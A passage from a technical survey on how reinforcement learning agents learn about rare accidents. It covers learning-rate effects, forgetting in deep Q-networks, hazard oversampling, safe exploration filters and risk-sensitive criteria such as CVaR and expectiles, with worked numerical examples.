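The 29-try memory comes from the learning rate, α. When α is constant, an outcome from k tries ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ in the Q-value. At α = 0.1, this weight halves about every 6.6 tries, so after 50 tries an accident has roughly 1/200 of its initial weight.

An agent is much less likely to relapse if it instead gives every outcome equal weight, by setting α = 1/n on its nth try of an action. Suppose its first accident, with L = 200, comes on try 30. The average stays negative until the agent has made 172 more tries without an accident, which has only an 18% chance of happening. The agent with α = 0.1 needs 29 safe tries, which has a 75% chance.

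Averaging also prolongs the effect of an early accident. If the first accident at L = 50 comes on try 10, the averaging agent needs 42 more safe tries before it accepts the gamble, compared with 17 for an agent with α = 0.1. According to Denrell, an averaging learner's bias can be significant in the short run but vanishes as samples accumulate. He proves that learners that give recent outcomes more weight have a similar bias.

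The usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the correct values requires the agent to keep trying every action and its learning rates to meet two conditions. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that chance fluctuations die out. A rate of 1/n meets both conditions. A constant rate fails the second, so the agent above never settles. A rate of 1/n² fails the first and can leave the agent stuck near its early estimates.

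When the learning rate is α = 1/n, the effect of a rare accident depends on what n counts. Some programs lower the learning rate with the total number of training steps, however often the agent has tried each action. Under α = 1/t, where t counts steps, an accident at step 10,000 with a loss of L = 200 lowers a Q-value of 1 by only 0.02. If the agent had tried the gamble on 5% of those steps and n counted the tries, the same accident would lower the Q-value by 0.4. An experimenter who uses the first schedule may conclude that the agent is insensitive to accidents, when the learning rate was just too low by then for one accident to change the Q-value much.

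Plain averaging is not always the best choice. In longer tasks, the new evidence includes the Q-value of the next state, which is badly wrong early in training, and the average retains those early errors. The average also responds slowly if the hazard becomes more frequent. Researchers often use a constant learning rate for these reasons, but an accident's effect on the agent's estimates then fades with later updates.

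### Rare accidents in a neural network

A table with a separate Q-value for each state and action becomes impractical when the states are camera images or continuous positions. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network, a function whose many adjustable parameters θ determine the Q-values of all states at once. Training changes the parameters to reduce the squared error

(Q(s, a; θ) − y)², with y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ)

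Here y is the same new evidence as in ordinary Q-learning. The agent stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and trains on batches drawn from it at random. Consecutive transitions resemble one another, and *Learning to Play* explains that the random draws break up these correlations and smooth the training.

If 1 in 10,000 stored transitions is an accident, about 1 in 310 batches of 32 transitions contains one, whatever the buffer's size. If the agent adds one transition to the buffer and trains on one such batch per step, it draws each transition about 32 times on average before the buffer discards it. A bigger buffer spreads those draws over a longer period without changing their average number.

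Infrequent draws need not bias the estimate, because a large loss produces a huge squared error that moves the parameters a long way when it occurs. But common methods of limiting such large updates can remove most of the hazard's effect on the estimate. The DQN that DeepMind trained on Atari video games in 2015 clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. With this clipping, the example gamble loses 1 instead of 200, and its expected value becomes +0.98. DeepMind also limited the effect of any single error on the parameters. If that limit is 1 and rewards are not clipped, the upward and downward corrections balance where 0.99 × (1 − Q) = 0.01 × 1. Because the limit discards the size of the loss, the Q-value settles at about 0.99 whether L is 50, 200 or larger, and more experience won't correct it.

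An agent can also forget a hazard it has learned to avoid. A table keeps an action's Q-value unchanged until the agent takes that action again, but a network's Q-values share parameters, so training on safe states can change the estimate for a dangerous state that the agent no longer visits. Fresh accidents would correct the estimate, but a good policy produces few of them. Suppose a buffer of a million transitions contains 100 accidents when the agent learns to keep away. A million steps later, newer transitions have replaced all 100. Exploration may not produce more accidents. If the danger lies five wrong moves off the agent's usual path and each wrong move has a probability of 0.05, the agent makes all five in a row about once in three million attempts.

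### The evidence from deep Q-networks

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed a DQN relapsing in this way in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). They built a task called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of similar size, and the reward on each step equals the position. The player falls if it goes past either edge, and the episode ends.

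A simple policy solves the task by moving right when the agent's position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge. As training continued, it began to move right at every position and walked off the hill. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

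Lipton and colleagues argue that the agent repeats disasters because it forgets them. Once the disastrous episodes have left the replay buffer, nothing in the training data discourages the agent from returning to the same dangers. A larger penalty cannot help because it disappears with the episodes. Keeping all past experience would only postpone the problem, since disasters would make up a shrinking share of the data. Their remedy adds a second network that keeps separate records of dangerous states and penalises the agent for approaching them. It ended the deaths in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs.

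One of their results does not fit this explanation well. They also tried replaying the disastrous states from memory more often than chance would, and it brought no improvement over the plain DQN. If the loss of those examples were the whole cause, replaying them should have helped at least somewhat. The researchers suggest that an agent needs warning of danger several steps ahead. That is plausible, but it would mean that part of the failure comes from learning the approach to the edge poorly in the first place. The algorithm as printed also computes the training target y with the same network it is training, without the delayed copy that DQNs commonly use for stability, so general instability may have contributed to the collapse.

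The falls in Adventure Seeker also differ from the rare hazard in the example gamble, because crossing the edge is fatal every time. Deaths become infrequent only because the agent learns to avoid them. An agent facing a 1% hazard has a harder task, because 99% of the times it takes the hazardous action, the outcome is evidence that the action is safe.

Lipton and colleagues write that an agent with a table never forgets what it has learned about its environment. This is true of actions the agent avoids. But as the example with α = 0.1 shows, a table can still lose the effect of an accident if the agent keeps taking the action and happens to get safe outcomes. To test separately for forgetting about avoided actions, an experimenter can turn off exploration while learning continues. A table then keeps the Q-value of the avoided action fixed, whereas a network's estimate may still drift.

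### Forgetting in newer agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of which change the task itself, confirm that deep reinforcement learning agents still forget. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated vehicles on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. Agents using PPO, an algorithm that learns from recent experience and then discards it, showed signs of forgetting after the tasks changed. Agents using SAC, which learns from a replay buffer, kept earlier skills while the buffer held enough samples of them. The buffer could hold a million transitions, so the first task's data began to disappear after step 1,000,000 and would have been gone by step 1,500,000.

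This supports what Lipton and colleagues argue about the buffer. But each parking task filled half the buffer with its own data, whereas a rare hazard might contribute a hundred transitions in a million. The result shows that many old samples protect a skill, but not whether a few would.

*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) describes the reverse imbalance. When the game gave a reward of 100 for a rare win, a penalty of 50 for a common death, and few other rewards, deaths dominated the DQN's replay buffer and its performance was 10.6%. A second version added small rewards throughout the level, and performance rose to 93.4%. The paper attributes the first failure to a shortage of good experiences in the buffer. But the added rewards also gave the agent more guidance at every stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the buffer's contents.

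Efforts to save memory could make the problem worse. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) presents a method that keeps a small buffer of recent transitions and a selection of those that fall out of it. In a simulated pinball task, it performed comparably to a recent-experience buffer 50 times larger. That is a good result for average performance, but average performance can stay high even when an agent loses its few examples of accidents. If a designer simply cut a buffer from 1,000,000 to 20,000 transitions, and 1 in 10,000 were an accident, the smaller buffer would contain two accidents on average and none about 14% of the time. A selective method would do better only if its selection rule favoured accidents.

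In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) report forgetting in every deep learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning, even when the task stays the same. They define forgetting as a loss of information in the learner's own predictions. They separate it from performance because a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in its score. They also cite earlier work on "policy churn", in which a few updates change the preferred action in a large share of states.

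None of these newer experiments repeats Adventure Seeker or includes a hazard with a probability near 1%, so how often current agents relapse into a rare danger remains unmeasured. Sanati and colleagues' distinction suggests a way to detect a relapse before the accident. The experimenter can keep a fixed list of dangerous states and, throughout training, record the network's Q-values for them and the number of accidents left in the buffer. If the Q-value of the hazardous action rises while the agent still avoids it, the agent is forgetting the danger, even though its return and accident rate have not yet changed.

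## Training methods for rare hazards and safer exploration

In a simulator, the experimenter can make a rare hazard occur far more often than it would in reality, so that the agent has enough accidents to learn from. A robot that learns in the real world has to improve with as few accidents as possible. All the methods below rely on knowledge the designer has before training starts, and they differ mostly in what that knowledge is.

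### Making the hazard more frequent

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating an average from samples in which some outcomes are deliberately too common. In the example gamble at L = 50, the simulator could trigger the hazard on half of all tries, although its true probability is 0.01. The program then multiplies each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated one. This weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for an accident and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a safe outcome. The loss of 50 therefore counts as −1 and the gain of 1 counts as +1.98, and their average is

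0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.49

which is the gamble's true expected value. The variance falls from about 25.7 to 2.2, so the agent needs roughly a twelfth as many tries to estimate the value equally well.

Among agents that average their outcomes over 100 ordinary tries, 26% wrongly refuse the gamble at L = 50 and 37% wrongly accept it at L = 200. When the hazard occurs in half the tries and the weights are applied, each error rate falls to about 0.04%.

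Without the weights, the agent learns the gamble's value in the altered simulator, where half of its tries give a reward of 1 and half give a reward of −50. The average is −24.5, so the agent refuses the gamble, and longer training does not change this. The agent ranks actions by their average return and has estimated that average correctly for the simulator it trained in, but an observer who did not know the simulator had been altered would probably call it risk-averse.

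In tasks with more than one step, the weight w multiplies all of the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · w · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Computing the weights correctly requires the true probability of the hazard. Suppose the designer believes it is 0.01 when it is 0.03. At L = 50 the gamble is then worth 0.97 − 1.5 = −0.53, but the weighted average is still 0.49, so the agent accepts. Importance sampling removes the error from having too few samples, but it does not correct an error in the assumed probability.

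It also doesn't make the agent try the gamble. An ε-greedy agent that prefers the safe action gambles only when it explores, however informative each try has become. In a simulator, the experimenter can force the hazardous action on a fixed share of training steps, because Q-learning can learn from actions its own policy would not have chosen.

Weighting the rewards causes a further problem for agents whose objective depends on more than the average return. The weighted outcomes, −1 and +1.98, have a standard deviation of 1.49, whereas the real gamble's is 5.07. An agent that subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the expected return should value the gamble at −0.52 and refuse it. If it computes the standard deviation from the weighted rewards, it values the gamble at +0.19 and accepts. Such an agent should use the weights to adjust how much each outcome counts in the estimated distribution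 and leave the outcomes themselves at +1 and −50.

### Choosing how often the hazard should strike

Triggering the hazard half the time is a guess. Frank and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts the rate during training. For each state it keeps two running estimates, T for what rare events contribute to the state's value and U for what normal operation contributes. It then sets the simulated rate to

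|T| / (|T| + |U|)

and keeps that rate away from 0 and 1 so that neither kind of outcome disappears from the data. An event that matters more to the value therefore occurs more often in training.

Their events occur whatever the agent does, but the formula also works for a hazard that an action triggers. In the example gamble at L = 50, T is 0.01 × (−50) = −0.5 and U is 0.99, so the hazard should occur on 34% of tries, rising to 67% at L = 200. At L = 50, the variance falls only from 2.2 with the fixed rate of one half to 2.0, so the adjustment hardly matters for a single gamble. It becomes useful in a task with many states, where nobody knows in advance which states a rare event affects most.

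The algorithm needs the true hazard rate and a simulator in which the program can change that rate. It does not need to know what happens in normal operation or after the event. Frank and colleagues tested it on small random environments with a 0.001 chance of a rare event. They compared it with an ordinary learning method that received 2,300 real steps for every step their algorithm received, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event. Over 70 runs, their algorithm still had the smaller error. It also did almost as well as an earlier method that requires control over every transition probability in the simulator.

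Their larger test simulated a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary method's fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

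In both tests, the agent's policy was fixed, and the algorithm only estimated how good it was. The network planner kept building a tree of links, in which one failure cuts off part of the network, however bad the estimate became. The experiments show that more frequent accidents give a better measure of danger, but they did not test whether an agent that uses this measure to choose its actions becomes safer.

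### Looking for a hazard in an unknown place

Designers can change the rate of a hazard only if someone has already found it. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a policy that is safe in nearly every situation when the designer has only a guess about the exceptions. The learner compares several policies during an exploration phase, in which accidents do no harm, and then must commit to one.

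Suppose a policy causes a disaster in one of 10,000 equally likely layouts. Random testing takes 10,000 trials on average to find it. If the designer suspects 100 of the layouts and the dangerous one is among them, random testing within that group takes about 100 trials. Each suspect layout then appears 100 times as often as it would in use, so the designer multiplies each result by 0.01 when estimating the rate of disasters in use.

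The post proves a version of this reduction in trials. Ordinary sampling needs more trials as the tolerated risk shrinks, whereas the number needed when sampling from a guess depends on how good the guess is. The guess can be mostly wrong as long as it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the dangerous situations at least a known fraction of their correct weight. If the designer in the example leaves the dangerous layout off the list, testing will never find it.

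*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that this is demanding, since the guess has to hold for every policy under comparison. The proof also assumes that at least one available policy carries no risk of catastrophe and that the learner knows how often each situation will arise in use. The post reports no experiment.

### Intrinsic fear

A deep Q-network can forget a hazard it has learned to avoid. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, replaying past accidents more often did not help. Their method, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise when an accident is near.

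The designer must supply a detector that recognises an accident once it has happened. After an accident, the program copies the last few states before it into a store of danger states and the episode's earlier states into a store of safe ones. The fear radius is the number of states before an accident that count as dangerous. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, all of its states go into the danger store.

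The second network, called the fear model, learns to distinguish states in the two stores. Half of each training batch comes from the danger store, labeled 1, and half from the safe store, labeled 0. The model's output F(s) estimates the probability that state s leads to an accident within the fear radius. Because the danger store is separate from the replay buffer, the model can keep training on old accidents after the buffer has discarded them.

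The fear model then lowers the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. (The printed algorithm omits γ here, although the paper's definition of ordinary Q-learning includes it.) With the penalty, an action that leads towards danger loses value several steps before any accident. Training was more stable when λ rose gradually from zero.

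Taking half of every batch from the danger store prevents forgetting, but it also exaggerates small risks. Suppose an agent crosses a weak plank on one step in ten, the plank breaks on 1% of crossings, and the fear radius is one step. Every state in the danger store is the plank, and so are about 10% of the states in the safe store. In a balanced batch of 100 states, the plank appears about 50 times with the label 1 and 5 times with the label 0. A model that fits these labels gives the plank an F of 0.91, although the true probability of an accident is 0.01. Importance sampling without weights produces the same distortion. An agent with a large λ would avoid the plank even when crossing it was worth the risk.

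Lipton and colleagues avoid the problem by assumption, defining an avoidable catastrophe as a state that the best policy should rarely or never visit. Their guarantee depends on the same assumption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a share d of its time in danger states. The policy that is best under the lowered targets then earns, on average, at most λd less per step than the best policy. At λ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the loss is no more than 0.005. At λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, the loss could reach 0.4 for the same d, or 40% of the highest possible reward per step.

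A second theorem covers an inaccurate fear model and shows that the loss from its errors shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. Both theorems limit how much reward the agent gives up, but not how many accidents it has. They also describe the best policy for the altered target, and a deep Q-network may not find that policy.

In Cart-Pole, the result depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. The researchers therefore set the radius to 20, and intrinsic fear then far outperformed the plain network.

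The experiments also included three Atari games, with each lost life counted as an accident. In Asteroids, where a ship has to avoid drifting rocks, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the plain network. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain network scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. This improvement is little evidence that intrinsic fear prevents forgetting, since the plain network had never learned the game. The fear penalty probably helped by guiding the agent before its first successful crossing.

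In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the agent without it but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy that risked lives to earn more points. If so, a better memory of past accidents would not have reduced the deaths. A larger λ, the weight on the fear penalty, might have, and trying several values would have been a simple way to check.

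### Starting from a safe policy

Importance sampling and intrinsic fear both rely on accidents during training, and importance sampling deliberately causes more of them. Outside a simulator, the agent must first learn about the danger from another source.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) starts with a controller that is safe but performs poorly. Its algorithm, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), first copies this controller. The agent stores pairs of states and actions, and in each new state it finds the nearest stored state. If the two are close enough, the new state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the controller chooses the action, and the agent stores it with the new state.

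The agent then explores by adding random noise to the stored actions. The paper calls the standard deviation of this noise, σ, the risk parameter. At σ = 0 the agent repeats what it has copied. Larger values take it further into unknown states, where the controller again takes over and steers it back. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only when the new one did better than expected.

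In one test, a simulated car had to drive round an obstacle into a garage. At σ = 0.0009, it had no collisions in 500 trials but parked barely better than the original controller. At σ = 0.09, its average reward was about 6.1 per trial, compared with 4.75 for the controller, but it collided an average of 78.8 times over ten runs. Increasing σ another tenfold caused many more collisions and lowered the reward. In a pole-balancing task, 126 of the 243 failures at a high setting occurred in the first third of training, because the agent gradually learned to stay further from the point where the pole falls.

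Despite its name, the risk parameter sets how much the agent explores, not how it weighs gains against losses. The extra collisions at σ = 0.09 are therefore mostly exploratory. The recommended way to choose the parameter is to start very low and raise it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great, so tuning it can itself cause accidents.

PI-SRL treats a state as risky only if it is unfamiliar, so it protects poorly against rare hazards in familiar states. In the parking task, the agent copied the controller over about 50 trials without a collision. A controller with a 1% chance of a collision per trial would also complete 50 trials without one 61% of the time, and the algorithm would then classify its whole route as safe.

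The learning rule makes this worse because it learns only from outcomes that are better than expected, and García and Fernández themselves describe it as risk-seeking. If exploration led such an agent to try the example gamble, the first attempt without an accident would earn more than the safe action, and the program would store the gamble. A later accident would lower the episode's reward so far that the program would discard the episode. The agent would therefore keep gambling whether L was 50 or 200. Discarding bad episodes prevents them from spoiling a good policy, but it also removes the only useful evidence of a rare hazard.

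The controller must also be safe under the conditions in which the agent learns. When the researchers tripled the car's steering noise after the copying stage, the car kept colliding even at σ = 0.

### Estimating the risk of each action

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that doesn't need a safe controller. The agent observes which nearby states are unsafe, but it isn't given the probability that each action will lead to one. It estimates these probabilities as it explores and blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high.

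For every state and action, the program counts how often each next state followed. The counts start at values that represent the designer's prior belief, and the estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. This is Bayesian updating of a Dirichlet distribution, which also measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

From these probabilities the program works out the risk of an action, ρ, which is the estimated chance of entering an unsafe state within m steps if the agent takes the action now and the safest available actions afterwards. The number m is the risk horizon, and it should not exceed the distance the agent can see. The program then adds a margin for uncertainty:

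Φ = ρ + √(V · C / (1 − C))

V is the variance of the risk estimate and C is the confidence the agent requires. The agent may take an action only if Φ is at or below a maximum accepted risk, Φ_max. It chooses among the permitted actions by Boltzmann exploration, and if there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. C falls as the agent revisits a state, so the margin shrinks and the agent can try more actions.

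If the example gamble starts with counts of 99 safe outcomes and one accident, the estimated risk is 0.01 and its variance is about 0.0001. At C = 0.9, the margin is 0.03 and Φ is about 0.04, so the agent may gamble if Φ_max is 0.05 but not if it is 0.03. The size of the loss doesn't affect this test and influences the agent's choice only through the Q-values, once the filter allows the gamble.

If the starting counts are one and one instead, the estimated risk starts at 0.5. Even with no margin, the agent would need 98 safe tries to bring the estimate down to 0.01, and a limit of 0.01 prevents it from making those tries.

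### What the bridge experiment found

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent has to cross a narrow bridge. Each move goes wrong 4% of the time. With five available actions, the agent slips in any particular wrong direction 1% of the time, so an accidental step off the bridge is about as rare as the loss in the example gamble. Episodes ended when the agent reached the goal, entered an unsafe cell or had taken 400 steps. The table gives averages over ten agents.

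| Starting belief | Φ_max | Episodes | Crossings | Accidents | Accidents per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty, no filter | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

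The filter greatly reduced accidents in every version, and most versions also learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. An agent that rarely dies early has more time in each episode to find the bridge.

A strict risk limit was harmful when the agent began with no information. At Φ_max = 0.01, the agent estimated that every action near an unsafe cell exceeded the limit, so it picked one at random. If no accident followed, that action had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent stayed in place beside an unsafe cell until it slipped. Its accident rate was more than twice that of an agent with the lenient limit of 0.33.

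More surprisingly, agents with the accurate belief had 14.4 accidents at Φ_max = 0.01, while those with the weak belief had 0.5. The weak-belief agents kept further away from unsafe cells because they overestimated the chance of slipping into a neighbouring one, at 6.25% compared with a true 1%. This overestimate would not have been clear from the accident count alone. When the researchers lowered Φ_max to 0.0033 for the accurate belief, accidents fell to 1.1 and crossings rose slightly.

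Overestimating danger can also stop an agent from doing its task. In a version with nine possible moves, agents with the weak belief and a limit of 0.01 crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, on average. With a limit of 0.33, they crossed 444.7 times but had 38.9 accidents instead of 14.5.

### Does looking further ahead help?

The same researchers tried two risk horizons in a small version of Pacman, where the agent has to collect two pieces of food before a ghost catches it. Training stopped once the agent had succeeded in more than 75% of its episodes so far. This took 311 episodes and 77 failures with a two-step horizon, and 275 episodes and 68 failures with a three-step horizon. Q-learning with a penalty for failure and no risk filter never succeeded in 1,500 episodes.

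Mitta and colleagues think the longer horizon probably improved results by helping the agent leave dangerous positions before escape became impossible. They also offer a simpler explanation. Looking further ahead raises every risk estimate, since more can go wrong in three steps than in two, so the filter blocks more actions, and lowering Φ_max might have had the same effect.

The evidence for any gain is also weak. Only one agent trained at each setting, so the difference could be chance. The stopping rule fixes the share of failures at just under 25%, so the drop from 77 failures to 68 results from stopping 36 episodes sooner. To separate the effect of foresight from that of general strictness, an experimenter could train several agents at each combination of m and Φ_max for the same number of episodes, then compare settings that block a similar share of actions.

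In theory, the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent repeatedly tries every reachable action in every state, but the filter is designed to block some of those attempts. The researchers accept that an agent with any guarantee of safety may never explore the whole environment. Until the agent has gathered enough experience, the confidence in the formula reflects the starting counts the designer chose.

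A filter can also keep the rate of hazardous choices low without the agent having learned to avoid them. If the filter blocks the gamble from the first step, the gamble's Q-value stays at its initial value, and the agent learns nothing about whether the risk is worth taking. In a simulator, the experimenter can test a trained agent with the filter on and again with it off, with learning and exploration disabled both times. Any hazardous choices that appear only with the filter off are ones the filter was preventing.

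## Setting how much weight the agent gives to bad outcomes

A risk-neutral agent with exact estimates takes the example gamble at L = 50. A designer who wants the agent to refuse can change its risk criterion, the quantity that training maximises. Some criteria adjust the average slightly, while others depend only on the worst outcome.

None of the criteria below helps an agent that has never encountered the hazard. In its data, the gamble's average outcome is 1, the variance is 0 and the worst outcome is 1, so the agent accepts the gamble under every criterion. The thresholds in this section therefore assume accurate estimates.

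### Penalising spread

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

E[R] − k · Var[R]

At L = 50 the gamble has a mean of 0.49 and a variance of about 25.7, so the agent refuses when k exceeds 0.019. For a single choice, the agent can learn the mean and variance by keeping running averages of the reward and the squared reward. Longer tasks are harder because the variance of an episode's total reward also depends on how rewards at different steps vary together.

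Penalizing variance also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 51 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. It can never lose reward, but it has the same variance as the gamble, so at k = 0.02 the agent turns it down. Low variance does not guarantee safety either. Geibel and Wysotzki (*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, 2011) found that a policy heading for the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible.

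Exponential utility, also known as entropic risk, weights losses more heavily the larger they are:

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βR)]

For small β, this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, as Malfaz and Salichs note in their comparison of older criteria. Under that approximation, an agent should refuse the gamble at L = 50 once β passes 0.038. The exact threshold is lower, about 0.024, because the exponential gives extra weight to a loss so far from the average.

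The learning rule for a single choice keeps a running average M of the transformed reward,

M ← (1 − α) · M + α · exp(−βr)

and takes −(1/β) · ln M as the action's value. With β = 0.1, a safe outcome enters this average as 0.90, an accident at L = 50 as 148, and an accident at L = 200 as about 485 million. At α = 0.1, an agent needs about 190 safe tries to recover from that last accident, compared with 29 under ordinary Q-learning. The criterion therefore also strengthens the hot stove effect.

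### Judging by the worst outcomes

Other criteria ignore most of the distribution. Value at risk is the return at the cutoff for a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the example gamble, the cutoff for the worst 5% is +1, because only 1% of outcomes are accidents. An agent that maximises this cutoff accepts the gamble however large L is.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging over everything in the worst fraction. In the gamble, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of accidents and another 4% of ordinary gains:

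(0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −9.2

The agent refuses the gamble, and it would refuse for any fraction below 51%. At 5%, a common setting, it accepts only if the loss L is smaller than 4. When L is 4, the gamble has an expected value of 0.95, so the agent gives up nearly all the gain to avoid a small, unlikely loss.

To train for CVaR, a program usually runs a batch of episodes, finds the worst fraction c, and adjusts the policy to improve the returns in that group. It can use the equivalent formula

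CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / c }

where the best η is the value at risk. Most episodes contribute nothing to the adjustment. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that out of N episodes only about cN contribute, although the size of the true gradient does not shrink with c. With 1,000 episodes of one gamble each and c = 0.05, the program learns from 50 episodes, of which about ten contain an accident.

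*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses this waste by also optimising a quantile, which lets the program use every episode. It reports much better sample efficiency in tasks where a risk-averse policy is easy to recognise. The extra signal would help little with the example gamble at the 5% level, since the 5% quantile is the same for every L.

The choice a CVaR agent makes also depends on how many gambles an episode contains. Suppose the agent must choose between always gambling at L = 50 and never gambling, which returns 0. With 100 opportunities, the worst 5% of episodes average about −76 if it always gambles, so it still refuses. With 1,000 opportunities, they average about +132, so it accepts, because the average total return grows faster than the spread around it. Mean minus variance and exponential utility add up across independent gambles, so an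 agent using either one makes the same choice for one gamble as for a thousand. A designer who wants the CVaR agent to refuse every time has to apply CVaR at each step instead of to the total return.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging an action by its worst possible result. Rewritten for rewards instead of costs, his rule is

Q(s, a) ← min(Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

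The estimate starts high and can only fall. After one accident it stays at −L, so the agent never takes the gamble again unless it explores. With accurate estimates, the agent refuses the gamble whenever L and p are both above zero, even if p is one in a billion. The rule is also useless when every policy has the same worst case. Geibel and Wysotzki point this out about their own test environment, where any route might end in a dangerous state.

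### Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed a small change to Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts an estimate by the learning rate α times the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. Their rule also multiplies this gap by 1 − κ when the new evidence is better than the estimate and by 1 + κ when it is worse, where κ lies between −1 and 1. Positive values of κ make the agent risk-averse, and κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

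The learned value settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. For the example gamble, a safe outcome raises Q in proportion to 1 − Q, and an accident lowers it in proportion to L + Q:

0.99 · (1 − κ) · (1 − Q) = 0.01 · (1 + κ) · (L + Q)

The agent is indifferent when Q = 0. At L = 50, this gives 0.99(1 − κ) = 0.50(1 + κ), so κ = 0.49/1.49, or about 0.33. The agent refuses the gamble if κ is higher. At κ = 0.5, for example, the gamble's value is −0.5. The same calculation at L = 200 gives κ = −0.34, so only a strongly risk-seeking agent takes that gamble. As κ approaches 1, the gamble's value approaches −L and the rule behaves like Heger's.

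Statisticians call the balance point an expectile. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning with unequal weights converges to an expectile, and *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) uses expectiles as the training goal. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the fact that a cautious expectile equals the lowest average return over a certain set of altered probabilities. In the gamble, κ = 0.33 has the same effect as raising the hazard's probability from 0.01 to just under 0.02.

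A risk-averse agent and an agent that overestimates risk can therefore make the same choices and store the same Q-values. An experimenter who uses this rule should also record a plain average of each action's outcomes, so that a Q-value distorted by the rule is not mistaken for a wrong estimate. Malfaz and Salichs point out that the learned values also depend on κ, so each new setting of κ needs a new training run. Their method, which has a "daring factor", avoids this retraining by storing the average and the worst result separately.

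The setting also changes how the agent learns. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.33, an accident at L = 50 lowers a Q-value of 1 to −5.8, and the value then takes 28 safe tries to recover instead of 16. Some of the agent's caution during training comes from this slower recovery.

Acting as if the danger were greater can be useful when the simulator is wrong. At L = 50, an agent with κ above 0.33 correctly refuses the gamble even if the designer has set the hazard's probability at 0.01 instead of the true 0.03. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related reason for risk-sensitive training. Its risk-neutral agent learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and performed significantly worse when the length changed.

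### Learning the whole spread of returns

Variance, CVaR and the worst case are all properties of the distribution of returns, and a Q-value contains only its average. Distributional reinforcement learning stores an estimate of the full distribution, Z(s, a), and trains it to match

r + γ · Z(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy takes next. The designer can then compute any criterion from Z. The first deep learning version, C51, came out in 2017 and estimates the probability of each value on a fixed list of possible returns. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, note that this requires the designer to know the bounds of the return in advance. If the list stops at −10, a loss of 50 and a loss of 200 look the same. They also note that these methods usually still select actions by the mean, so a distributional agent is risk-neutral unless the designer adds a criterion.

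Later versions store quantiles, the returns below which given shares of outcomes fall. For a single choice, the update for the quantile θ at level τ is

θ ← θ + α · (τ − 1[r < θ])

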